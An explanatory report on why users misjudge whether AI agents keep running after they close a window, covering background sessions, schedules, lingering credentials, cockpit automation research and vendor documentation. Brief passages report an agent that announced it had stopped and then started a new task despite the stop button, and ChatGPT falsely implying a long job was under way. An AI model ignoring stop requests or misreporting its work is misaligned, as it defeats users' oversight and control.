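# Users' mistaken beliefs about whether an AI agent keeps acting after they leave

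## What can continue after a user closes an agent's window

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by sorting email, editing documents, running programs or booking a flight. The user usually directs it through a window, such as a browser tab, a phone app or a terminal (a text window where programmers type commands). A session is one continuing conversation or piece of work between a user and an agent.

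A chatbot that only answers questions has nothing left to do once it has answered, but an agent may keep working after the user closes its window. Some agents continue long jobs in the background, some start work every morning without a new request, and some have standing permission to use a person's email or calendar. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can keep working after the user closes the chat.

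A person who has closed the window may wonder whether the task they started is still running, whether the recurring job they set up will run again, and whether the agent can still reach their accounts. They can be wrong about each in either direction, believing that a live agent has stopped or that a stopped agent is still working. Closing the window doesn't settle any of these questions. The interface on the screen, the process doing the work, the schedule that starts new work, and the credential that permits it may seem like one thing, but they are separate. Each lasts for its own length of time and is turned off separately.

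### Interface, process, schedule and credential

On some products, closing an agent's window closes only the interface, which is whatever the user looks at and types into. According to Open WebUI's *Automation and integrations*, the company's browser-based agent keeps working when the user closes the tab, and the user can also message it from Telegram or Slack. One agent can therefore have several interfaces, and closing one leaves the rest open. But the user does lose the obvious place to check on the agent. *Calm Agent* (2026), a position paper on how people manage long-running tasks, describes users who must reopen an agent's interface and read through old messages to find out where a task stands.

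The process is the running program that passes the user's request to an AI model and carries out the action the model chooses. It ends when it finishes or crashes, when its machine goes down, or when somebody presses a working stop button. A foreground session is tied to an open window or terminal, while a background session runs without one.

A scheduled task is a saved instruction that the agent carries out at set times without a new request, and an event-triggered task is one that it carries out when something happens, such as an email arriving. A schedule starts a process when a task is due, but there may be no process between runs, so an agent with a full week of work ahead can look finished. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* documents a developer platform where scheduled tasks are stored in a database, survive a restart of the agent, and can do anything that a message from the user could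 do, including send email.

An agent may also run on a schedule the user didn't write. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants, describes "heartbeats", timers that run a model periodically even when the user has sent nothing. One assistant, Sentient, can run maintenance when the user is away, reconciling duplicate records, resolving contradictions and possibly refreshing its stored picture of the user. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, connecting a financial account may create a weekly update task that the user never requested.

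The credential is what lets the agent into an account. It can sit unused for weeks and still work.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent by what it retains between sessions, whether or not it runs continuously. The survey treats the record of open tasks, the conditions that trigger action and the credentials as separate kinds of stored information, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

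The off switches are separate too, and companies don't document all of them. In October 2026, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* by reading their privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation. They found a documented way to pause or delete scheduled and background tasks for 14 of the 25 products where such a control would apply, and a documented way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state for 11 of 28. They didn't test whether the controls work, and they may have missed some that appear only after a login, so some of the remaining products may have these controls too. They also say that an agent is truly gone after a task only if its access, integrations with other software, scheduled jobs and entry points are all removed.

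### The user's computer or the provider's servers

A local agent runs on the user's computer. The model usually runs in a data centre, but the program that calls it and carries out the actions can run only while the user's computer is awake. A cloud agent runs that program on a provider's servers, and the user's computer serves mainly as a screen and keyboard.

Closing a laptop's lid can therefore pause an agent that runs on the laptop but not one that runs in the cloud. A MacBook goes to sleep by default when its owner closes the lid, although the owner can change that, for instance with the open-source app that Kasiya (2026) describes in *This Open-Source App Keeps Your MacBook Awake Even With The Screen Closed*. Sleep freezes a local process, which may resume when the machine wakes, or its connections may have dropped in the meantime. In *Add option to disable computer sleep while an agent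 is running*, elijahcarrelgrailbio, a user of the coding agent Cursor, asked the company for a setting to prevent sleep. The company replied that Cursor already keeps the computer active while an agent is running, but cannot override the sleep that macOS enforces when the user closes the lid. It recommended its cloud agents, which run regardless of the state of the Mac.

Unlike closing a laptop's lid, a power cut ends a local process, but a cloud process doesn't depend on the user's electricity. PostHog, a software company whose desktop app can run agents locally or in the cloud, tells users that a cloud agent will keep working if they close the app or shut down the computer.

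| Event | Agent on the user's computer | Agent on a provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| The user closes a tab or window | The process may end or go on, depending on the product | The process usually goes on |
| The user closes the laptop lid | The computer normally sleeps and the process freezes | The process goes on |
| The user's power fails | The process ends once the machine loses power; a schedule saved on disk remains but can start nothing until the machine is on again | The process goes on |

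Some products fall between the two columns. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can run in the cloud. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, cloud sessions keep running when the desktop app is closed, but they can't reach the user's computer. A task that needs a folder on the laptop therefore continues but can't do the part that uses that folder.

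Cowork also shows how a correct belief can go out of date. *Claude Cowork can now keep working even after you close your laptop* (Agarwal, 2026) reported the move to the cloud in July 2026. Someone who had learned from experience that closing the laptop interrupted a Cowork task could be wrong the following week without having done anything differently. Anthropic let existing users choose whether each new session ran locally or in the cloud, and in the newest version tasks run only in the cloud. Two sessions that look much the same on screen can therefore behave differently when the user closes the laptop.

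### Permission that outlasts the task

A user who connects an agent to an email account normally signs in with the email provider and approves a list of permissions. The provider then issues credentials to the agent's software, which never needs her password. An access token is a credential that lets software use an account, usually for a short time. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that the software exchanges for new access tokens, so it can keep using the account while the user is away. Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential before it expires.

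Engineers recognised the problem of forgotten permissions well before there were AI agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised a way for an app to cancel its own tokens under OAuth, a widely used system for letting one piece of software into an account held with another. The standard was meant to prevent permissions from remaining valid without the user's knowledge after they log out or uninstall the app, but it doesn't make cancellation automatic when an app is uninstalled.

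An app can also have a good reason to keep its token. IndieWeb's *token revocation*, a short wiki page for people who run their own websites, says that the publishing app Quill doesn't revoke its token when the user logs out, because its post-by-email feature has to work without an active session. An agent scheduled to run at seven every morning needs to keep its token for the same reason.

Instead of using a token, an agent that operates a browser may be logged in to a website as a person would be. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which covers an agent of this type, advises users to log out when done and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions.

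In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) name two kinds of persistence that a user is likely to confuse. Task persistence lets work pause, resume or continue while the user is elsewhere. Authority persistence lets an agent keep credentials or permission to act after the original interaction. Neither implies the other. An agent that has finished its only task may still hold a working token. It then has residual authority, meaning permission to act that remains after the task it was granted for has ended. Conversely, a scheduled task may remain active after the user has revoked the token, so it still starts but fails. Zhu and Cai regard lasting permission as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because a scheduled agent that can repeatedly change live systems may do so after policies have changed or its assumptions have expired. They want such agents to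 have explicit renewal conditions, a means of revocation, and spending limits.

There is little research on this. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works they examined dealt with authority, and almost none dealt with invalidating a token after the consent behind it has lapsed.

### Two ways of being wrong

A user who believes a running agent has stopped has no reason to check on it. The agent may also be acting under looser rules than the ones she remembers from using it. In Open WebUI's agent, scheduled runs edit files and execute commands without asking for approval of each action, since nobody is there to click "Allow". If she is instead mistaken about whether the agent still has access, she may leave behind only an idle token. But whoever holds that token can still use it to access the account, and Lodderstedt and colleagues gave the abuse of abandoned tokens as one reason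 for cleaning them up.

A user who believes that a stopped agent is still working leaves the job undone. For example, she closes her laptop at six while an agent is running on it, expects a finished report at nine, and finds that it has made no progress since she left. She usually discovers the error when she looks for the result. This may take much longer if the agent was watching for something, such as a delivery notice or a price change, because a stopped monitor looks the same as one with nothing to report.

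### An example: the morning email

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort her Gmail inbox at seven every morning. She approves the access, watches the first run, and closes the tab. A month later she deletes the agent's app from her computer and phone. Have the daily runs ended, and has the agent's access to her inbox ended?

The interface is gone from those two devices, but the provider's website may still show the same agent, and so may a chat program she once connected it to. She would need to know where else she can open the agent and whether her account with the provider still exists, since deleting an app usually doesn't delete the account.

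Whether an agent's process continues after a user leaves depends on when the user leaves and where the process runs. Sorting an inbox might take a few minutes, so for most of the day no process is running. If a user deleted the app during a run, a local process would probably end with the app, while a cloud process would probably finish sorting the inbox.

The schedule is harder to judge. If the app kept it in a file on her computer, nothing is left to act on it. If it is stored on the provider's servers, it can still start a new process at seven tomorrow. To find out, she would have to check the provider's list of tasks. Product rules about similar actions don't help her much. OpenAI says, for example, that deleting the chat that belongs to a scheduled task in ChatGPT pauses the task, but it doesn't follow that deleting an app does the same.

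Google issued the credential, so she can be sure of withdrawing it if she does so through her Google Account. Google tells users to go to the account's linked apps page, select the app, open its details and choose "Remove access". The agent's window may never have shown her that page. Google also notes that deleting an account with an outside company doesn't affect the Google Account, so she would still need to check the page even if she closed her account with the agent's provider. If the agent had been reading her mail through a logged-in browser instead of a token, she would have to end that login separately.

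With a cloud agent, her most likely mistake is to think everything has stopped when the agent is still filing her mail each morning, with no app left to show it. With a local agent, the sorting has probably stopped, but the permission may still be in place. Removing access at Google shuts out an agent that relies on tokens, regardless of the other three parts, though an access token already in use may work until it expires. Removing access doesn't cancel the schedule, so the task may still start at seven the next morning, fail to open the inbox, and stop.

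## Human-factors theory: how a wrong belief leads to unnoticed actions

People misjudged what machines were doing long before AI agents existed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined such errors in offices, power stations and aircraft. Their work helps explain why a user can wrongly believe for weeks that an agent has stopped and see nothing that corrects her.

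### Mode errors and misleading displays

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it behaves. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980), a report to the US Office of Naval Research, described a mode error as believing that a task is in one mode when it is in another. Someone who types a password without noticing that caps lock is on makes a mode error. So does a user who closes a chat and goes home believing the agent is off when it is running in the background.

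A mode error requires both a user who loses track of the machine's state and a machine that treats the same input differently in different states, as Woods and Sarter (1998) point out in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a review of research on cockpit automation. Closing a window is such an input, since it ends the agent's work on some products but not on others.

Two users can make the same mode error for different reasons. One has never learned that a background session keeps running after she closes the window, and an explanation would help her. The other knows this but has forgotten which of her sessions was running in the background, so she needs a display that shows which one it is.

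Norman also watched people use an office copier that worked only after they inserted a plastic card and entered a budget number. They often left the card in the slot, because they could get their copies without removing it and felt finished once they had them. Norman called this a cleanup error. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, workers closed valves for servicing and failed to reopen them, which he put in the same category. A cleanup error doesn't spoil the task at hand, but it can cause trouble later. An agent's leftover access to an account is much like the card in the slot, because getting a finished report from the agent doesn't prompt the user to withdraw its permission.

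A display can mislead even people who check it. During the same accident, a relief valve stuck open while its indicator showed it as closed, because the indicator monitored the signal telling the valve to close, not the valve itself. A high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve suggested that it was open, but the operators already knew of a slight leak that could explain the heat. An agent's interface would have the same fault if it showed "cancelled" as soon as the provider received the cancellation request, whether or not the process had ended.

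In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) called the gap between a system's physical state and what a person needs to know about it the "gulf of evaluation". To cross it, she has to perceive the state, interpret it and compare it with what she wanted. Delay makes this harder because she may forget what she changed before she sees the result. Norman's own refrigerator took 24 hours to settle after he adjusted it. A user who tries to stop an agent that runs once a day has to wait about as long to find out whether she succeeded.

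### Automation surprises in the cockpit

Pilots of modern airliners spend much of a flight supervising automatic systems. An automation surprise, a term Woods and Sarter take from their earlier work with Billings, occurs when the automation does something the crew didn't expect or doesn't do something they expected. By the time the crew are surprised, what they think the system is set up to do has differed for some time from what it is actually set up to do.

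Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without having just been told to, the user's mental model (her working idea of how the system behaves) has gaps, and she gets little feedback about what the system is doing or will do next. A scheduled agent is designed to act without a fresh instruction, and closing its window removes much of the feedback, so the user's main protection is an accurate mental model.

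The two researchers drew partly on their own simulator experiments. In one, 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers included events and questions to test whether the pilots understood the flight management system, which can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each participant did and said.

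Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on unusual tasks. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling back the throttles and braking, but left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which was controlling engine power and at that speed would have pushed the throttles forward again. They answered as if moving the throttles were enough to take control from the machine, much as a user may assume that closing the window is enough to stop an agent. Later in the flight, six pilots thought they could switch off the automatic approach by pressing its button a second time, which wouldn't have worked.

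The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The symbols that depended on it vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice. Some said afterwards that they hadn't known about the gaps in their knowledge. A missing symbol is a poor warning because people have to work out what its absence means, and a closed chat gives users only this kind of evidence.

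The pilots were volunteers in a scenario designed to expose confusion, and in some tests they only described what they would do. The figures therefore aren't estimates of how often pilots make such errors on actual flights.

According to Woods and Sarter, when crews do discover a misunderstanding, they generally discover it from the aircraft's behaviour, not the displays. They may notice, for example, that the plane has flown past the point where it should have started descending. Pilots can catch the mistake at this late stage because they are aboard. An agent's user may not get that chance, since the agent may have changed a file or sent a message somewhere she has no reason to look.

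Silence from an automated system is also hard to interpret. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed missing feedback for many of the difficulties that others attributed to too much automation. He imagined a captain handing the controls either to an autopilot or to a first officer. A first officer who had to correct the plane's course more and more would probably mention it, whereas an autopilot would keep correcting silently until it could correct no further.

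Norman also described a 1979 commuter plane crash that involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated and didn't answer the first officer's callouts, but he rarely answered them anyway, so his silence seemed normal. In a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated, the other crew took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise it and correct the situation. Similarly, when an agent reports only after it has finished, users can't tell from its silence whether it is working, waiting or no longer running.

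### From a closed window to an unnoticed action

Suppose the user who deleted her email agent's app believes the sorting has stopped, but a cloud agent still sorts her inbox every morning. She takes the missing icon and the lack of messages from the agent as proof that it has stopped. A notice that a daily task was still active, shown when she deleted the app, could have prevented the error, as could knowing that the app and the schedule are separate.

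She then stops checking, and so loses her chance to find out that she is wrong. As Norman argued in 1989, people can update their mental model of an automated system only through the feedback it gives them. That feedback now has to come to her, perhaps as an email after each run or a monthly list of active tasks. Woods and Sarter distinguish data that merely exists from data that a person can readily notice and make sense of. An accurate entry on a settings page she never opens is the first kind.

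The next morning the agent is due to run, and her belief doesn't affect whether it does. The belief does no harm if nothing happens, which may be because the schedule has expired, the agent has lost access to the account, or it needs her approval to continue.

This time it succeeds, and the agent files a message from her landlord under "Newsletters". She would notice that the message was missing only if she were expecting it. She would be more likely to notice an action in a more prominent place, or one that led somebody else to complain. Even then, she has to connect it with the agent. If she notices the result but blames the spam filter, she will still believe that the agent has stopped.

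Later actions can build on the mistake. If the agent uses past filing as a guide, it will put the landlord's next message in the same folder. The user assumes the landlord hasn't written and misses a deadline. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly documented incidents with AI systems and found that 152 involved an error nobody noticed before it affected later actions or people. In 38 of these, the system was working largely on its own, which lets an agent carry an error from one step to the next. The sequence can still end if a later step checks the original messages instead of relying on the earlier filing. The user can easily move an email back, but doing so won't undo a missed deadline.

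All of this can happen when the agent is working correctly. It could file every message exactly as she once asked, even though she no longer wants it to.

### When the user starts a second agent

The opposite belief, that the agent has stopped, can also lead to unwanted actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send invoices to 40 customers, sees no progress for ten minutes, decides that it has crashed and starts another. If the first agent was only slow, both work through the list and some customers receive two invoices. Norman warned in 1989 that without feedback people may not know whether a machine has received their request. In his copier study, people made a simpler version of this error when they lost their place in the sequence and put a second original on top of the first.

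The harm depends on the action. Paying a bill twice sends the money twice, while adding a label to an email that already has it changes nothing. Two agents editing one document can undo each other's work, because each may start from a version that the other has since changed.

The second agent's success may also strengthen the user's mistaken belief. When it reports that the invoices have gone out, she has the result she wanted and takes it as evidence that the first agent had stopped. If she has instead recreated a daily task that she thought had lapsed, the task runs twice every day. She may later cancel the copy she remembers and believe the task has stopped, while the original keeps running.

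A product could prevent this by showing the user the active tasks before it starts a new one. The service receiving the request can also help, for instance by refusing a second payment for the same invoice number.

### An invented numerical illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent runs a job every hour, and 5% of the runs change something outside the chat, such as a file or a calendar entry. If the user wrongly believes for 30 days that the job has ended, the expected number of changes in that time is 24 × 30 × 0.05 = 36. A time limit that ended the job after seven days would reduce this to 24 × 7 × 0.05 = 8.4.

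Now suppose she has a 10% chance of noticing each change, independently of the others. On average, (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 9 changes pass unnoticed before she sees one. At 1.2 changes a day, the tenth happens after a little more than eight days. If she then realises what is happening and stops the job, she will usually prevent most of the 36 changes. All 36 happen if she notices none of them, or if she notices some but doesn't suspect the agent.

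The seven-day limit can also end the changes without correcting her belief. Each run has a 0.5% chance of making a change that she notices, so the chance that she notices nothing in 168 runs is 0.995 to the power of 168, or about 43%. In that case, she still believes the job stopped a week earlier, and she may assume the same about the next one.

Treating each change as a separate chance for her to notice is probably too optimistic. If the changes all end up in one folder that she never opens, she is no more likely to notice 36 of them than one.

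### From pilots to ordinary users

Theory can explain how the error might happen, but it can't show how common it is among people who use agents. Wang and colleagues' collection is closer to the subject than the cockpit studies, but it contains only publicly reported failures, and they say their counts don't show how often each kind occurs in use. People are unlikely to report an action that nobody noticed, so public records may be especially poor evidence about this error.

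It is also uncertain how well findings from pilots apply to ordinary users. Woods and Sarter report that most breakdowns between crews and automation have no significant consequences, partly because skilled crews catch or work around them. Most people who use an agent have no comparable training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recalls the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who supervise automation need skill to know what to look for. By that reasoning, ordinary users should do worse than pilots, but their job is also easier in some respects. A pilot close to the runway may have only seconds to work out what the automation is doing, while an agent's user can often spend five minutes looking through a list of tasks.

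Even in aviation, researchers still disagree about why automation surprises happen. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts an explanation based on the individual's thinking with one in which people and equipment make sense of a situation together. For AI agents, the first explanation would focus on what users know, and the second on what the product and its notices enable them to know.

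The pilots in the simulator also knew that the automation was there and that supervising it was part of their job, but they were mistaken about what it would do. A user who thinks her agent has stopped believes there is nothing left to supervise, and the experiment didn't test how long that belief can last.

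## Product documentation: what closing, detaching and quitting do to a running task

Companies that make agents publish help pages explaining what the agents are designed to do when a user leaves. The intended result often depends on a detail the user may have no reason to notice. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the same command can end the work in one window and leave it running in another.

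### Foreground and background sessions in Claude Code

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Typing "claude" in a terminal starts a foreground session. According to Anthropic, closing the terminal ends that session unless the programmer has moved it to the background.

Claude Code's agent view is a screen that lists a user's background sessions and shows which are working, which need her and which are done. It came out on May 11, 2026, according to *Claude Code Agent View*, and Anthropic still calls it a research preview, so its commands may change. Before that, programmers who wanted several agents working at once kept a terminal tab open for each, or ran them in tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive after their window closes. Anthropic's announcement, *Agent view in Claude Code*, described the result as "an overloaded mental ledger" of things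 to do next. A user can start a background session from agent view, or turn a foreground session into one by typing /bg or by pressing the left arrow key when the prompt is empty.

A background session doesn't need a terminal because a separate program, the supervisor, runs it. Claude Code starts the supervisor the first time the user opens agent view or moves a session to the background. Each session has its own process under the supervisor, and a terminal is only a way to view it. Attaching means connecting a terminal to a background session, and detaching means leaving the session without ending it.

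The supervisor restarts a session if its process crashes. It stops a session's process if nobody has attached to the session for about an hour and the session has either finished or is waiting for the user's next message. The conversation stays on disk, and the session resumes from there when the user replies. A session that is waiting for the user's permission to do something keeps its process, but it can't take that step until the user answers. Users therefore can't reliably tell from the process alone whether a session is making progress or is over.

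The supervisor runs on the user's computer and can fail. If it stops on a Mac or Linux machine, its sessions stop too unless a new supervisor connects within about a minute.

### What each way of leaving does

The last column of this table follows Anthropic's documentation. The middle column is a guess at what a newcomer would expect, based on how other terminal programs and laptops behave. It doesn't come from a study of users.

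| What the user does | What a newcomer might expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the terminal on a foreground session | The agent stops | The session ends |
| Types /exit in a foreground session | The agent stops | The session ends, in some cases after a warning |
| Types /bg in a foreground session, or presses the left arrow with nothing typed | The arrow key moves the cursor | The session moves to the background and goes on |
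| Types /exit while attached to a background session | The agent stops | The user detaches and the session goes on |
| Presses the left arrow (with nothing typed) or Ctrl+Z while attached | Ctrl+Z suspends the program | The user detaches and the session goes on |
| Presses Ctrl+C once while attached and the agent is responding | The program quits | The response stops but the session stays open |
| Presses Ctrl+C twice while attached, with nothing typed | The program quits for good | The user detaches and the session goes on |
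| Closes the terminal while attached | The agent stops | The session goes on |
| Lets the computer sleep during a background session | The agent stops, or keeps working | The process freezes and resumes when the computer wakes |
| Shuts the computer down during a background session | The work resumes after a restart | The session stops, and the user has to reopen it |
| Types /stop while attached | The current step stops | The whole session ends |

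The /exit command quits whatever the terminal is showing. In a foreground session, it quits the agent itself. In an attached session, the supervisor runs the agent and the terminal shows only a view of it, so /exit closes the view. In agent view, /exit closes the list of sessions, and every session continues.

Suppose a programmer has two terminal windows open, one with a foreground session and the other attached to a background session. She types /exit in both, and both conversations disappear, but the first agent stops while the second keeps working. This is a mode error of the kind Norman described, and little on the screen helps her avoid it, because an attached session accepts nearly all the same commands and shortcuts as a foreground one. Typing /status would show a foreground session as "interactive" and a background one as a "background job", but only someone who already suspected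 a difference would think to check.

Claude Code does warn users about the opposite mistake, which is expecting work to continue when it will stop. If a user exits a foreground session while certain background work is still running, such as work by helper agents that the main agent started, Claude Code displays a warning that the work will stop and offers to move the session to the background. Anthropic describes no similar warning for a user who detaches and leaves an agent running.

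The agent can still change the project after she leaves. A session keeps its permission mode when it moves to the background, so if she had allowed it to edit files without asking, it can still do so. Sessions that start in the background usually work in a separate copy of the project. Anthropic instructs Claude to commit its changes there (save them as a new version) and push them to the project's remote repository if there is one. Claude does this without asking unless her own instructions reserve those steps for her, so a programmer who thought the second agent had stopped at six could find its work on the team's server the next morning. Claude may also open a draft request for colleagues to review the changes, but it may not merge them or push to the main branch.

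A background session is preserved when the computer sleeps, but an agent that was in the middle of a response may be unresponsive afterwards. If it is, the supervisor restarts it when the user opens the session. Shutting down the computer stops the process, and the interrupted work doesn't resume until the user opens the session and asks the agent to continue. Agent view marks the interrupted session "failed" if it last made progress within the past 48 hours and "stopped" if it has been longer. Both kinds appear under the heading "Completed", together with sessions that did finish, so a user who glances at the heading could think the job is done.

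Even moving a session to the background can interrupt part of its work. Commands already running in the background move with the session, as do repeating tasks, but a monitor, which watches for some event, has to stop. Claude Code asks the user to confirm before it stops a monitor, but not before it stops a command that the agent is running in the foreground. After the user presses the left arrow, it waits about ten seconds for such a command to finish and then stops it. The agent then has no record that the command started, so it may run it again and repeat work already done.

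### Stopping a background session

An attached user can end the session by typing /stop. From agent view, she can select the session and press Ctrl+X, and from an ordinary terminal she can type "claude stop" followed by the session's ID.

A newcomer to agent view may not realize that whether a message stops a task depends on its exact wording and where she types it. One panel lets her reply to a session without attaching to it. A reply there consisting only of /stop ends the session at once, but "please stop" joins a queue of messages and doesn't interrupt the agent. Every prompt typed in a separate box at the bottom of the screen starts a new session, so if she types "cancel the test run" there, she gets a second agent while the first carries on.

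By default, commands the agent started in the background also carry over to the next process when the session's current one stops. Deleting the session ends them. But deleting it in agent view can also remove the separate copy of the project that Claude made, including any uncommitted changes, so a user in a hurry to stop everything could lose work she wanted.

Claude Code notifies a user when a background session finishes, fails or needs her attention, but only while agent view is open. If she has a foreground session open instead, a small count at the bottom shows how many background sessions are waiting for her. If she has closed every terminal, she gets neither signal, so she may not find out what happened to a session she has forgotten.

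### Agents on a provider's servers

ChatGPT Work is OpenAI's agent for long tasks such as researching a topic or building a spreadsheet. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, Work runs in the cloud when people use it on the web or a phone, and they can continue the same chat on another device. *What Is ChatGPT Work?*, go9x's guide for business teams, adds that a cloud task keeps running when the user's machine is off, so it doesn't need an open tab. If a task is still running when the user ends a voice call with Work, the task can continue in text.

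OpenAI's article is less clear about how to stop a task. It says users can review progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions, but it doesn't mention a stop button or closing the tab. Because important actions need approval, a task that a user leaves overnight may also spend most of the night waiting for her.

Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, has a cloud version whose tasks can continue while the user's computer is asleep. A forum thread titled *Unable to cancel Codex task* shows a stop button on the cloud version's web page. The ChatGPT phone app can also show some Codex tasks running on the user's desktop, but OpenAI warns that this remote access is separate from running a task in the cloud. If a programmer is following one task of each kind on her phone when her desktop goes to sleep, the cloud task could be the only one that keeps running.

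Keverenge reports that Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, have an Activity View where users can watch and redirect ongoing work. Users can also write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them. OpenAI says that a Dot uses read-only tools for its unprompted background research, which limits the damage if someone forgets that the Dot is there.

Two research agents, which search the web and write a report, have more explicit help pages. Kimi, a Chinese AI service, tells users of its Deep Research feature that they can leave the page during the 10 to 25 minutes a task normally takes and will get a notification when it finishes. In the same advice, Kimi warns that clicking the "Stop" button or closing the page counts as using the task's credits. This is a billing rule, but a hurried reader could conclude that closing the page stops the research. Kimi also advises users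 to refresh a page that seems stuck before ending the task, since the agent may still be working.

Mistral's *Can I cancel a running Deep Research?* directs users of the company's research agent to a "Cancel" button in the chat where they started the task. They have to confirm, and they can't resume the task afterwards. Someone who has closed the tab must first find that chat again.

| Agent | When the user closes the tab or terminal | Where to stop or control it |
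|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, foreground session | The session ends | In the terminal |
| Claude Code, background session | The session goes on | /stop in the session, or Ctrl+X in agent view |
| ChatGPT Work on the web | The task goes on | In the chat, though OpenAI's main article names no stop button |
| Codex in the cloud | The task goes on | A stop button on the web page |
| OpenAI's Dots | The agent goes on | Activity View, to watch and redirect work |
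| Kimi Deep Research | The task goes on | A "Stop" button |
| Mistral Deep Research | The cancellation page doesn't say | A "Cancel" button in the original chat |

Sometimes the stop control is in a place that has little to do with the agent. Users of Paradime's data-engineering software used to have to go to the "Budget & Consumption" page, among the billing settings, to see and stop background agents. Paradime's *Live agent runs in the DinoAI app* (2026) announced in July that they could now do this in the agent's own app.

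### Why a rule learned once stops working

A programmer who knows only foreground sessions has correctly learned that closing the window stops the agent. If she expects the same of ChatGPT Work on the web, she will leave a task running. Someone who started with Work, where she can close everything and return to a finished report, might expect the same of a background session in Claude Code. That session survives the closing of the terminal but makes no progress while her laptop is asleep.

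A rule can also fail within one product. Work in the ChatGPT desktop app can run on the user's computer, where it can use local files, or in the cloud, where it can't reach them directly. *ChatGPT Work*, a university guide from Chico State, describes the two as separate environments. The automation software company Zapier calls them two quite different versions with one name, and quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who calls this "spectacularly unintuitive". Claude Code has a similar split, since Anthropic also offers it in the cloud and lets users move sessions with the `--cloud` and `--teleport` options.

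The desktop app lists ordinary ChatGPT conversations together with Work chats, but ordinary conversations apparently don't continue a task after a reply ends. A writer for TechRadar gave ChatGPT a long transcription job, received an estimate of two to three hours, and found the next day that nothing had happened. ChatGPT then generated a message stating that it couldn't work in the background after a reply had ended. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one fits OpenAI's description of Chat as a tool for quick, conversational help. ChatGPT's earlier messages had given the writer the false impression that the job was under way, though the same expectation would have been reasonable in Work.

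Updates also change how long tasks can run and whether they continue after the user leaves. In 2025, Ars Technica's reviewers complained that tasks in the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes. By July 2026, OpenAI was promising that Work could stay with a project for hours, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). Microsoft's *Background Chat*, a release note for one of its chat applications, announced that long requests could now finish after the user leaves the chat page. Its example is a user who goes to another part of the app, so the same may not hold if the user closes the browser.

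Published advice can be wrong about a product's current version. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, writes in a guide that Claude Code's background sessions end when the user closes the terminal, and recommends tmux to keep them alive. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sessions keep running. Using tmux would merely be unnecessary, but a reader who trusts the guide may also close the terminal to stop her agent and leave it working.

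### Whether users read the documentation and the software follows it

Documentation helps distinguish intended behavior that surprises people from a bug. Anthropic intends background sessions in Claude Code to continue after /exit, so a better explanation or a clearer screen might prevent that misunderstanding. If a session continues after /stop, however, the software is broken. A user who sees only that her agent is still running can't tell whether this is intended or a bug.

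A help page is not evidence that anyone has read it. *ChatGPT*, OpenAI's index of help articles for that product, lists about 150. A user who wants to know what might continue after she leaves could need the articles on Work and Codex, scheduled tasks, deep research, Dots and connected accounts, and she would first have to know that her question had several parts. Someone who thinks she already knows the answer may not look at all. In *AI stops when tab closes*, a thread on the forum of the software company Fibery, a user described reloading the page as a substitute for the missing stop button, and a reply said that reloading doesn't stop the AI.

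Users who do read a help page may find it partly out of date. OpenAI has retired ChatGPT agent, and the product's help page now begins with a notice directing people to Work. Further down, though, it still lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available" and explains how to use it.

Documentation also cannot prove that the software works as described. The Codex user who started the thread about cancelling a task had found the stop button, but each click produced an error and left the task unchanged. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a thread on Cursor's forum, an agent displayed a message that it had stopped and was waiting for instructions, then immediately began a new task. Someone replied that this was a critical bug. A user who closed the window after reading the agent's message would have had good reason to believe it was idle.

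## Product documentation: when scheduled tasks run, pause and expire

A scheduled task can start work weeks after the user last thought about it, in a session she has never opened. Whether it does depends on the rules for what starts, pauses and ends a task. Companies set these rules differently, and Anthropic changed its own several times during 2026.

### How a recurring job works

A user of Claude Code's cloud scheduler first saves a prompt, the instruction the agent will receive each time. According to Anthropic, she also chooses the code repositories the agent may work in and its connectors, or links to outside services such as Slack. She then picks one or more triggers, each of which can be a time, an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, or a request from another program. If a task has both a nightly schedule and a GitHub trigger, removing the schedule doesn't stop the task.

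When a trigger fires, the scheduler normally starts a new session and gives the agent the saved prompt. Two GitHub events in quick succession start two sessions. The user can open each run from the task's history, but she won't find it in an earlier conversation.

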